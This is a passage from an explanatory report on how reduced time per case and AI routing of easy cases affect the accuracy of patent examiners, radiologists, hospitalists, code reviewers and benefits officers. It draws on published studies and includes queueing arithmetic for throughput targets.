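One interpretation is that people can find a good balance when the task gives them time and feedback. Evans and colleagues also mention that people may instead have a preferred level of caution that is hard to change, and the best level for this task may have happened to be close to it. If reviewers are like this, they may keep requiring about as much evidence as they did in a mixed queue, whether or not that suits the cases that remain.

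Participants were "too cautious" only for tasks in which the penalty for an error was a missed point and a short delay. The same caution could be right for a reviewer whose errors leave a family without income, so the experiments are poor grounds for telling reviewers to speed up.

### From moving dots to case files

The trade-off between speed and accuracy should carry over from the laboratory to a review queue, since nearly any decision gets worse if a person ignores enough of the evidence. The exact numbers are much less certain, because the experiments involved decisions that took between a tenth of a second and several seconds, and none measured the strength of the evidence in a benefits claim or an X-ray. The 12-minute example shows how errors would rise if the model held. Only studies of rushed professionals can show whether errors do rise that way.

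In the model, evidence arrives at a steady average rate for as long as a person waits. A reviewer's evidence arrives unevenly, and she has some control over the order. If she opens the most informative document first, her first minutes add more accuracy than in the model and her later ones add less. The later minutes can also matter more, as when a claim stays undecided for a quarter of an hour until a phone call to a landlord settles it. A reviewer who stops such a case after five minutes misses nearly all the accuracy she would have gained from the extra time.

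A file also contains limited evidence, sometimes too little to decide the claim, whereas the dots and arrows kept providing more. Suppose a fifth of the claims in a queue depend on an unrecorded conversation, so she has only a 50% chance of deciding each of them correctly, while the rest resemble the hard case above. If she spent an average of 12 minutes on each answerable claim, she would get 18% of the whole queue wrong. With 5 minutes, she would get 27% wrong, and even with unlimited time she would get at least 10% wrong. When routing leaves more unanswerable cases in the queue, an employer gains less by giving reviewers more time for every case, and it becomes more important that reviewers can recognise the unanswerable ones and pass them on.

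Feedback is probably the largest difference. Participants in these experiments learned within seconds whether they were right, and many still did not find the best policy after hundreds of trials. Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, a review of research on decisions under changing conditions, conclude that people need extensive training or obvious differences between cases to learn when to adjust their thresholds. They add that this learning seems to rely on rewards and may become less reliable without feedback. A benefits officer may hear about a wrong refusal months later, if the claimant appeals, and may never hear about a wrong approval. She does see how many cases she closes each day, so she can learn how much time a lower threshold saves her, but she has little chance to learn how many more errors it causes.

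## What happens to professional reviewers who are given less time per case?

A reviewer can be under pressure because she has few minutes for each case, works long hours, or has many cases waiting. These pressures often rise and fall together in workplace records, so it is hard to tell whether haste or long hours caused an increase in errors. The speed-accuracy trade-off concerns only the minutes per case. The United States Patent Office cuts that time whenever it promotes an examiner, so its records are unusually useful for studying the trade-off.

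### Patent examiners who lose time with each promotion

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious from what people already knew. They spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's arguments. The patent office sets the expected hours by technical field and pay grade, and checks every two weeks whether examiners are keeping up. A promotion cuts the expected hours for the same kind of application by 10 to 15%. "I'm essentially fighting for my life," one junior examiner told consultants hired by the office.

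*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) follows about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using records of 1.4 million applications. The table gives the hours allowed for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. It also shows how much more often examiners in all fields granted patents than they did in the lowest grade.

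| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) | Rise after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, with power to sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as many hours as those in the lowest grade, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), they also argued that doubling examination times would lower the grant rate by 19 points. That estimate is partly an extrapolation, because doubling would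 give junior examiners more time than anyone in the table had.

### Was it the lost time or the promotion?

The design comes close to isolating time pressure because little else about the work changes when an examiner is promoted. Supervisors assign applications at random within teams of eight to fifteen examiners, with occasional exceptions for reasons such as an examiner's backlog, so a promoted examiner should keep getting the same mix of applications. Comparing her with her earlier self also removes the effect of lasting differences in leniency between examiners.

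Examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion, so the effect of promotion can be separated from that of experience. From GS-12 upwards, the grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell if the examiner stayed in the same grade. After more than eight years at GS-14, it was over 5 points lower than at the start of that grade. If examiners simply became more lenient with experience, the rate would rise within a grade. Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either, since examiners also get raises within a grade without losing any time per case.

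Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as a cause. The last two promotions allow an examiner to sign some or all of her decisions without a senior colleague's approval, which could make her less careful regardless of how much time she has. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks.

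Frakes and Wasserman reply that the examiners cut back mainly on rejections for obviousness, which usually require finding several earlier documents and explaining why a specialist would have combined them. Obviousness made up an average of 45% of the grounds for rejection, and this share fell by 5 percentage points between the lowest and highest grades. The other kinds of rejection levelled out. Time pressure would explain this pattern, but so might poor supervision, since an examiner who wanted to avoid work might also cut the most laborious part first.

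The evidence that examiners searched less is weaker. On an average patent, the examiner rather than the applicant found 55% of the earlier inventions cited. This share fell by about 5 percentage points as examiners were promoted, but by only 2 after adjusting for experience. The share is also a rough measure of effort, because it covers only successful applications and depends on how many documents the applicant supplied.

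### Which way do hurried examiners err?

In the diffusion model, hurrying adds errors in both directions. But patent examiners lean towards granting because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it in the time she has is supposed to grant it. At the Israeli parole boards, refusal was the quicker ruling. A hurried reviewer's default decision may therefore depend on which option requires more justification, so the same time pressure could make one agency too generous and another too harsh.

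No independent record existed of which inventions deserved patents, so Frakes and Wasserman examined 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices. Those offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices allowed 44% of these inventions. After adjusting for experience, the figure was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

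This small decline in the average suggests that the additional patents were much weaker. Suppose an examiner grants 60 of every 100 applications before her promotions and 75 afterwards, and the share of those grants that also succeed abroad falls from 47% to 40%. About 28 of the first 60 would succeed abroad, compared with 30 of the 75, so the 15 additional patents would add only about two successes. The foreign offices can make mistakes too, but an American examiner's promotion gave them no reason to be stricter with the inventions she reviewed.

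The study did not sort applications by difficulty. Grant rates rose in all 37 technical fields, not only the most complex ones. The fall in obviousness rejections suggests that the additional grants went to applications whose faults take a long time to find, but applications that look easy can have such faults too.

### Radiologists reading at double speed

In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) selected 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. Five radiologists each read 12 scans at their normal speed and a different 12 at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 readings (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

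The increase is roughly what the diffusion model predicts, since halving the time for a person who makes 10% errors should raise her error rate to about 19%. But the experiment was a small pilot. A rough calculation from the counts puts the increase between 3 and 30 percentage points, and even that range treats the 120 readings as independent, although they came from only five people. If the difficulty levels were equally common, each had about 15 readings at each speed, too few to show whether errors rose more on hard scans.

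A miss leaves an abnormality out of the report, so these errors lean towards calling a scan normal. In an earlier experiment by Edwards and others, fourteen radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds. They also leaned towards calling images normal under time pressure, raising fewer false alarms. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not keep it up. Fewer false alarms and more misses together would suggest that hurried radiologists report fewer abnormalities overall, rather than becoming worse at judging what they see.

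A newer study of brain, head and spine imaging, described in AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors*, supports this distinction. It separated perceptual errors, in which the radiologist overlooks an abnormality, from interpretive errors, in which the radiologist sees it but misjudges what it is. Shifts with perceptual errors averaged 49.5 examinations, compared with 43.3 for shifts with interpretive errors. Volume therefore seems more closely related to overlooking abnormalities than to misjudging them.

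Reading more scans does not necessarily mean spending less time on each, however. A radiologist can also read more by working longer, and every additional scan is another chance to make an error. The study also found that 25.4% of the errors were on brain MRI scans and 18.7% on head CT scans, but comparing the risk of error between them would require knowing how many of each the radiologists read.

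Radiologists outside an experiment can also choose which scans to hurry. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* reports a suggestion by the 2015 pilot's researchers that a radiologist under pressure might set a complex case aside until she is less tired. She can read simple scans in the meantime if the queue is mixed, but putting a case off gains her little in a hard-case queue, because the next scan is likely to be just as difficult.

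### Are slower readers more accurate?

Slower decisions often aren't more accurate than faster ones, even though one might expect them to be if less time causes errors. In a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, Lazic compared the reporting times of scans that turned out to have discrepancies with those of control scans. Radiologists took an average of 25.8 minutes to report the CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes to report the controls. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The samples had only 27 and 30 examinations, and CT times varied by about 16 minutes from scan to scan, so the study could have missed a difference of several minutes.

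Even a large study of this kind would be difficult to interpret, because hard cases take longer and produce more errors. In the earlier diffusion-model example, a reviewer who spends 2 minutes on each easy case and 5 on each hard one gets 10% of the easy cases and 22% of the hard ones wrong. She would get only 10% of the hard cases wrong if she spent 12 minutes on each, but a manager who looked only at her records might conclude that taking longer does no good, because her slower decisions are wrong more often.

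Comparing radiologists with each other has a similar problem, since a skilled radiologist may be both faster and more accurate than a less skilled one. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a review in which Muroff and Berlin discuss slower radiologists' claim that they take longer because they are more careful. Muroff and Berlin don't accept the implication that faster radiologists are, as a rule, careless. They also warn against generalising from studies with few radiologists and a limited number of scans, a criticism that applies to the 2015 pilot.

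The reply is a good reason not to rank reviewers by speed. It is a much weaker argument against the patent study, which compared the same examiners under different time limits, or the pilot, in which the same radiologists read at both speeds. An employer setting a throughput target needs to know how changing a reviewer's time per case affects her accuracy.

### Do more patients matter more than more days?

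Hospitalists, doctors who care for patients on hospital wards, often work about a week without a day off and then have a week's rest. *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hospitalists' decisions got worse as the days of work went on. The study covered 43 hospitalists at two American hospitals, who worked a combined 1,306 days in early 2022 and saw a median of 13 patients a day.

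The team recorded whether any of five events happened each day, including prescriptions for drugs that counteract each other, dangerously low blood sugar, and blood transfusions that guidelines might not support. At least one occurred on 23% of days. The number of days the doctor had already worked made no clear difference, but each additional patient raised the odds of an event by 10.7%. The odds were 58% higher on days with more than 13 patients than on other days.

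Kruer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy workloads may threaten the quality of care. But a doctor with more patients has more opportunities for an event, even if she treats each one just as well. If each patient had the same independent chance of an event, and 13 patients produced an event on 23% of days, a fourteenth would raise the odds by about 9%, well within the study's margin of error of 2% to 20%. So the result is little evidence that a patient was at greater risk on a busy day.

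The evidence against an effect of consecutive days is also weaker than it seems. The estimated increase in the odds was 2% per day, but the data are compatible with an increase of up to 9%. Over six further days, 9% a day would compound to about 68%, which is larger than the difference between light and heavy patient loads. The relation with patient load was clearer, but the study can't establish that load matters more than the number of consecutive days worked.

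The researchers classed three of the five events (unnecessary transfusions, head scans and avoidance of penicillin) as signs of choosing a conservative default. But they analysed all five together, so the result doesn't show a shift towards defaults specifically. Some of the decisions may also have been correct, since the researchers identified them from records without knowing the doctors' reasons. They did not analyse patients by difficulty or measure how long doctors spent on each one.

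A much larger study found almost no harm from busy days. Stevens, Hatfield and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Health Outcomes Among Patients Admitted on Busy vs Less Busy Days for Hospitalists*, analysed 754,160 admissions of older Americans to 959 hospitals. Hospitalists saw at least six more patients on average on the busiest quarter of their days than on their other days. Of the patients admitted on those busy days, 10.5% died within 30 days, compared with 10.7% of the others. Readmission rates were nearly the same, and patients admitted on busy days stayed about two hours longer.

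Unlike the events in the smaller study, deaths and readmissions do not depend on the doctor's opinion, but they are crude measures of decision quality. Patients stayed more than five days on average, so a hurried decision on the first day might have been corrected on the second, and colleagues may have helped on busy days. The study covered only the 25 most common groups of diagnoses and had little information on how ill each patient was, so it could have missed harm to the most difficult cases. Doctors did not call in more specialists on busy days, which suggests they were not escalating more cases to save time.

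### Code reviewers when the number of changes doubles

Software developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges them into its code. In June 2025, an executive at a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

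The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

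The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include a comment. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while people still approved about half without comment. Approvals without comment therefore rose from a little over half of human reviews to about 70%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If approving without comment is the default decision, reviewers moved towards it.

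Yet the company's usual measures hardly changed. The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that neither measure captures undetected defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain.

The merge rate is the share of changes that reviewers let through, so it reveals very little about whether they make good decisions. It would rise if they stopped reading and approved everything. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the review, but a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 4 of every 100 pull requests contain a serious fault and reviewers catch half of these. If they start catching only a quarter, the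 faults they miss rise from 2 to 3 in every 100 pull requests. If developers revert one in ten of the faulty changes that get through, reverts rise from 2 to 3 in every 1,000. Missed faults have increased by half, but a manager could easily overlook the increase in a chart of reverts.

Developers may also be repairing faults with new pull requests. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, each developer's bug fixes had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Developers were not disproportionately likely to submit a fix soon after merging AI-written code. This is evidence against a surge of new faults, but the researchers could not link a fix to the change it repaired.

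Code reviewers have also been leaving fewer comments relative to the amount of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human comments per thousand lines of code in pull requests. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use and 46% for the rest. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, the same share as in early 2024, so a count of completed reviews would not have shown the decline. Fewer comments do not necessarily mean worse review, since automated reviewers may have pointed out the problems first, or the code may have become wordier.

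Neither study measured how many minutes reviewers spent, and reviewers whose load doubled could have taken some of the extra time from their other work. He and colleagues recorded how long pull requests took. Among those that received human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Most of that time may have been waiting, so the longer times don't show that reviewers read more carefully. The study also did not compare easy and difficult changes, so we can't tell whether reviewers saved their comments for the changes that needed them most.

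### When there are no easy cases to hurry

These reviewers had mixed caseloads, and none of the studies measured whether they preserved time for difficult cases by spending less on simple ones. If they did, the same cut in average time would probably do more harm in a queue of only difficult cases, where there are no simple ones to take time from.

The patent study is the closest match to a queue of difficult cases in one respect, because even a routine application takes hours and a decision depends on a long search. The patent office also gives examiners more time in harder fields. A GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence but only 19.7 for one in compound tools. Halving the time still raised grant rates, so allowing more time for harder fields does not protect reviewers if the total is too low.

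Its findings should apply best to queues of long files, such as benefits claims with sixty pages of bank statements, where further reading may give a reviewer reason to change her mind. They apply less well to blurred X-rays and disputes with no written record, where there is little more to find.

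## What has been measured in queues that a machine has already filtered?

The most direct test of a hard-case queue would compare the same professionals' decisions on equally hard cases before and after a machine took over their easy ones. Breast screening comes closest to this test, because some programmes have let software influence which mammograms (breast X-rays) radiologists read.

Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a Spanish study in which software classed low-risk mammograms as normal and no radiologist read them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a Swedish trial in which radiologists read every mammogram, but low-risk ones got one reading instead of the usual two. In the German programme studied by Eisemann and colleagues, software tagged mammograms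 as normal but left them in the queue. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers a similar arrangement for chest X-rays. In separate experiments, Pesenti and colleagues, and Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) in *Human-AI Collaboration*, gave online volunteers images that a classifier had passed on to people.

| Study | What happened to the easy cases | How direct the evidence is |
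|---|---|---|
| Spanish screening, in Allegretto | Software removed them | Closest match, but software also helped with the remaining cases |
| Swedish screening, in ecancer | One reading instead of two | Partial, since radiologists still read every case |
| German screening, by Eisemann and colleagues | Software tagged them | Indirect, since the researchers only simulated removal |
| Chest X-rays, in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* | Radiologists saw the software's findings | Indirect, since all films stayed in the queue |
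| Galaxy pictures, by Pesenti and colleagues | Volunteers saw only deferred pictures | Direct on how people respond to routing, but not on difficulty |
| Everyday pictures, by Hemmer and colleagues | Two groups saw only deferred pictures | Weak, since the deferred pictures were easy for people |

### Averages change even when reviewers do not

Removing easy cases can lower a reviewer's overall accuracy, from 92.6% to 80% in the earlier example, although her skill hasn't changed. Any before-and-after figure from a filtered queue could include this effect.

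Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, provide enough detail to repeat the calculation with real decisions. They took 114,229 mammograms that radiologists in a Californian health system had already read, and scored each with software that estimates cancer risk. They then worked out which ones the software would have removed at various thresholds, including one that would have removed 75%. The table compares averages for the full queue with those for the remaining cases, using the same decisions and reading times in both columns.

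| Measure | Full queue | Remaining cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reviewer: correct decisions | 92.6% | 80% |
| Californian radiologists: correct decisions | 91.8% | 88.1% |
| Californian radiologists: cancers caught | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Californian radiologists: women without cancer called back | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| German radiologists: mean reading time | About 50 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Chest X-rays read without software: mean reading time | 14.8 seconds | 18.4 seconds |

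If the software filtered their queue, the share of cancers the Californian radiologists caught would rise by 7 percentage points. A manager would think they had improved if he looked only at that share, or that they had become overcautious if he looked at false alarms. The share would rise because the software would mostly remove cancers that radiologists also find difficult. They had caught only 63% of the cancers it would have removed, compared with 90% of the rest.

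Average handling time also rises after routing even if nobody slows down, because the removed cases were quicker than average. For the same reason, the share of time saved is smaller than the share of cases removed. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that removing all the mammograms tagged as normal would cut the number of examinations to read by 56.7%. At their average reading times, those examinations would account for only about 43% of the radiologists' reading time.

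Figures from content moderation, customer support, security alerts and claims handling also need to be checked for changes in the mix of cases, which may shift an average on their own. If a chatbot takes over short calls such as password resets, the average call to a human agent gets longer even if agents spend no more time on each remaining problem.

### What happened when software removed low-risk mammograms

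The Spanish researchers, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, studied 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024 and compared standard reading by two radiologists with a method in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. According to Allegretto, radiologists using standard reading recalled 4.8% of women for more tests and found 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women. With the partly automated method, they recalled 5.5% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000.

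Under the new method, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, and all the recalls came from that third. They recalled about 15% of the women whose images they saw, compared with the usual 4.8%. The harder mix of cases explains most of the difference. But the overall recall rate also rose by 7 women per 1,000, and removing examinations cannot by itself produce more recalls. If the women were comparable under both methods, radiologists must have recalled some whom they would otherwise have cleared.

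This is the best evidence that professionals decide differently in a filtered queue, but it does not show that they decide worse. Tired radiologists might recall more women out of caution, but those extra recalls should then find few cancers. Under the new method, radiologists found about one additional cancer for every seven additional recalls, roughly the same yield as under standard reading. They seem to have found more cancers by accepting more false alarms.

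The radiologists also had the software's help in reading the remaining cases, so the make-up of the queue may not have caused the change. Bernstein and colleagues list other reasons detection might improve after software removes low-risk cases. Radiologists have fewer cases to read, a larger share of those cases contain cancer, and knowing that the software kept a case may make them more suspicious. The last two could also lead them to recall more healthy women.

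The effect also depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammograms, the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and detection by 1.6 cancers per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles, both stayed about the same, although the workload fell by a similar amount (65.5%, compared with 62.1%). Even a stable recall rate suggests that radiologists recalled some extra women, since they would normally have recalled a few of those whose examinations the software removed. But if a harder queue were the main cause, the changes should have been more similar for the two types of image.

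The Swedish trial is a stronger comparison because researchers assigned women to the two methods at random. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* gives the results for 105,915 women. With software support, radiologists did 44% less screen-reading and found 29% more cancers, without more false positives. The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, was no worse by the trial's standard. Interval cancers are a useful check on reviewers because they include cancers that every reader missed.

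However, the Swedish queue became only moderately harder. If all low-risk examinations got one reading and all others got two, a 44% reduction in readings means about 12 in every 100 women had a second reading. These women's examinations would make up about 21% of all readings, up from 12% under standard double reading. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial suggests that a modest concentration of difficult cases does little harm when reviewers also get help, but it is much weaker evidence about an unaided reviewer who sees only difficult cases.

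### Simulations that assume people stay the same

Many other estimates of the effects of routing come from recalculating old decisions. Researchers take cases that people have already judged, mark some as decided by software, and leave the human decisions on the rest unchanged. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) calls this an assumption of "consistent behavior". *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) also projects how accurate radiologists would be if software decided both the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring cases. Because these calculations assume that people would judge the remaining cases as they did before, they can show how software and human errors would combine, but not whether the new queue would change how people judge.

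Some workload figures are also simulated. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* gives a simulated saving of 44%, the same figure as in the Swedish trial, for a method in which software replaces the second reader in some cases. The method the researchers used in practice added an extra check by software, which increased the workload by 6%.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated removing every mammogram tagged as normal in a German screening programme. Compared with the group read without software, the recall rate would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers. In Spain, where software did remove low-risk mammograms, the recall rate rose by about 15%. This shows that the recall rate can move in the opposite direction from a simulation's prediction, but it doesn't prove the German simulation wrong, because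 the two programmes used different software and different kinds of assistance.

Bernstein and colleagues are unusual in considering that radiologists might catch a different share of cancers in a filtered queue. At a lower threshold than the one in the table, the software would remove 36% of the mammograms, and with them 30 cancers that the radiologists had caught. The remaining mammograms would include 129 cancers that the radiologists had missed. If they caught 30% of these in the filtered queue, they would gain about 39 cancers, more than the 30 lost. If they caught only 10%, they would gain about 13, and the programme would miss about 17 more cancers than before.

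The researchers stress that these percentages are hypothetical and that nobody knows the true figure. All four of their scenarios also assume that radiologists improve. If fatigue or time pressure instead made radiologists miss 5% of the 686 remaining cancers they had previously caught, they would miss another 34, bringing the programme's additional missed cancers to 64 with the 30 that the software removed. In this example, a small decline in human judgment does about as much harm as the software's mistakes, so a safety estimate that leaves it out could be badly wrong.

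### Experiments with cases that a machine passed on

In the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, 196 volunteers each labelled 20 distorted pictures of things such as aeroplanes, bears and boats. One group saw a random selection. The other two saw only pictures that the software had passed on to people, and the researchers told just one of them about the software. Those two groups got 84.5% and 83.7% of the pictures right, compared with 67.1% in the group with random pictures. They also rated their satisfaction with the task higher, averaging about 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.4.

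These figures are weak evidence that people do better in a queue of cases the machine finds hard, because the software also estimated how likely a person was to be right. It compared that estimate with its own confidence and passed on the pictures that suited people better. It would have got only 60% of the deferred pictures right by itself. The queue was therefore hard for the machine but fairly easy for people. Routing by machine confidence alone would not select cases this way.

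Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to greater confidence, because volunteers who received deferred pictures felt more capable. But volunteers rated their confidence after labelling the pictures, so easier pictures could have made them both more accurate and more confident. The volunteers' improvement was about 3.4 pictures out of 20, and the researchers estimated that confidence explained only about half a picture of that. They would need to compare the groups on the same pictures to learn whether deferral itself helped.

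Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, found that people and software performed better together when the software delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the software. This is a reason to let software route cases, but combined performance doesn't show what happens to the reviewers. It can improve even if reviewers get worse at the hard cases, as long as the software does well enough on the others.

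Pesenti and colleagues designed a better test of whether the queue changes people's judgment. They had 226 volunteers each classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. To imitate a queue filtered by software, they used pictures that a classifier had deferred to people. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, the second saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth ones. Every group's pictures came from the same two pools, and nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

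Volunteers were right 75% of the time in the evenly split group, 65% in the mostly smooth group and 66% in the mostly non-smooth group. The different mix of pictures cannot explain the gap. In the evenly split group, accuracy was 72% on smooth galaxies and, judging from the published averages, about 78% on non-smooth ones. At those rates, the mostly smooth group would have been right about 73% of the time and the mostly non-smooth group about 77%, which is roughly 8 and 11 percentage points higher than their actual scores.

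Accuracy fell only on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. For smooth galaxies, it fell to 62% when most pictures were smooth and rose to 79% when few were. Since people improved on the rarer kind, they probably changed how readily they gave each answer rather than losing the ability to tell the galaxies apart.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the volunteers expected a more even mix. A student who has answered "B" five times in a row may start to doubt the next "B" for the same reason. In the two uneven groups, but not in the evenly split one, volunteers who gave a different answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong. The analysis was exploratory, and professionals who know what their queue usually contains may not have this problem. Earlier research on airport security and breast screening found the opposite error, in which people overlook things that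 rarely appear.

The experiment shows that people can respond to a routing policy, but it does not show that hard cases tire them. It varied which kind of galaxy was common, not how difficult the pictures were, and no group had easy pictures mixed in. The researchers also removed poor-quality pictures and those on which fewer than 60% of earlier raters agreed, which probably excluded many of the hardest ones. Accuracy did not decline over the 150 pictures, but the researchers had chosen that number to avoid fatigue.

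Routing can also make a queue more evenly balanced between cases with and without a condition. In a set of chest X-rays that Pesenti and colleagues used to test three routing methods, only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the software decided 90% of cases, it passed on between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung images. If 3.2% of new X-rays also showed a collapsed lung, they would make up about 12% to 16% of the human queue. Radiologists would see the condition about four or five times as often as before, so they might be less likely to overlook it.

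### Do reviewers spend the time they save on hard cases?

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* found no sign that radiologists used the time saved on easy cases to examine hard ones more carefully. In late 2021, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays, and they could see the software's findings for two months but not for another two. When the software had found nothing abnormal, seeing this result shortened the average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When it had found something, the average was 18.6 seconds with its findings and 18.4 without, which was not a clear difference.

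The software therefore made the radiologists faster on easy films, but did not lead them to spend longer on difficult ones. They still had a mixed queue, and nobody had removed films from it to give them more time for the rest. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes removal for chest X-rays in the United Kingdom only as a proposal.

Some of the German radiologists created a harder queue for themselves by reading the easiest examinations first. They read the mammograms tagged as normal one after another from a separate list in the software's viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. Eisemann and colleagues could record reading times only in the software's viewer, so they could not tell whether radiologists slowed down during these harder runs or began to hurry towards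 the end.

Even better records of reading time would cover only part of a radiologist's day. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* examined Norwegian breast centres, where radiologists spend just 30 to 60 seconds on each screening examination and also do other work, such as examining women with symptoms. If software replaced one of the two readers, radiologists would do half as much screen-reading, but their overall workload would fall only slightly or moderately. A claims officer or content moderator who reviews cases all day would have fewer breaks from a hard queue.

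None of these screening results shows whether radiologists worked less overtime, stayed longer in their jobs or had to meet new targets once software took over some of the reading. They also do not compare a radiologist's first hard case of the day with an equally hard one several hours later. Baer and Schnall's bank study did follow officers working through a filtered queue, but it had no comparison group working through a mixed one.

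## Does a throughput target set for a mixed queue still work when only hard cases remain?

A reviewer who works as fast and as carefully as before can miss her throughput target after routing, because the target was based on an average that included easy cases she no longer gets. Suppose that in a benefits office 70% of claims take 2 minutes and 30% take 12. The mean is 5 minutes (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12), so her manager sets a target of 12 claims an hour. If software then decides all the 2-minute claims, she can close only 5 an hour. If the manager keeps the old target, she has 5 minutes for each 12-minute claim. In the earlier diffusion-model example, that reduction in time raises her error rate from 10% to about 22%.

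### How much work the software removes

Of every 100 claims, the 70 easy ones took 140 minutes and the 30 hard ones took 360. The software has therefore removed 70% of the claims but only 28% of the working time.

The same calculation works for any queue. Let *m* be the old mean handling time, *s* the share of cases the software decides, and *r* the mean time reviewers used to spend on those cases.

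Share of work removed = *sr*/*m*

New mean handling time = (*m* − *sr*)/(1 − *s*)

Dividing 60 by the new mean in minutes gives the number of cases a reviewer can close in an hour. If the software in the benefits office decided only half of the easy claims, *s* would be 0.35, the new mean would be 6.6 minutes, and she could close about nine an hour. To work out the new rate, a manager needs not only the old average but also *r*, which a record of cases closed per day does not contain.

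### How long cases wait

Claimants care less about cases per hour than about how long they wait. Even a reviewer with time to spare builds up a queue, because cases that arrive at random sometimes arrive close together. If one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, queueing theory gives the mean wait before she opens a case:

Mean wait = λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here λ is the number of cases that arrive per minute, and E[*S*²] is the average of the squared handling times. Utilisation, ρ, is the share of her working time that arriving cases require, which equals λ times the mean handling time. Squaring gives long cases extra weight, because a long case is more likely to be in progress when the next one arrives and makes that next case wait longer.

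If ten mixed claims arrive each hour, they take 50 minutes to handle, so utilisation is 83%. The average squared handling time is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 144 = 46, and the mean wait is 23 minutes. After routing, only the three hard claims arrive each hour, so utilisation falls to 60% and the mean wait to 9 minutes. The top of the formula hardly changes, falling from 7.7 to 7.2, because the hard claims were already causing nearly all the congestion. The wait falls because the reviewer has more free time to catch up.

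The next table applies the formula to an office that used to receive 100 claims an hour and now receives only the 30 hard ones. Each reviewer has her own queue.

| Reviewers | Claims each receives per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
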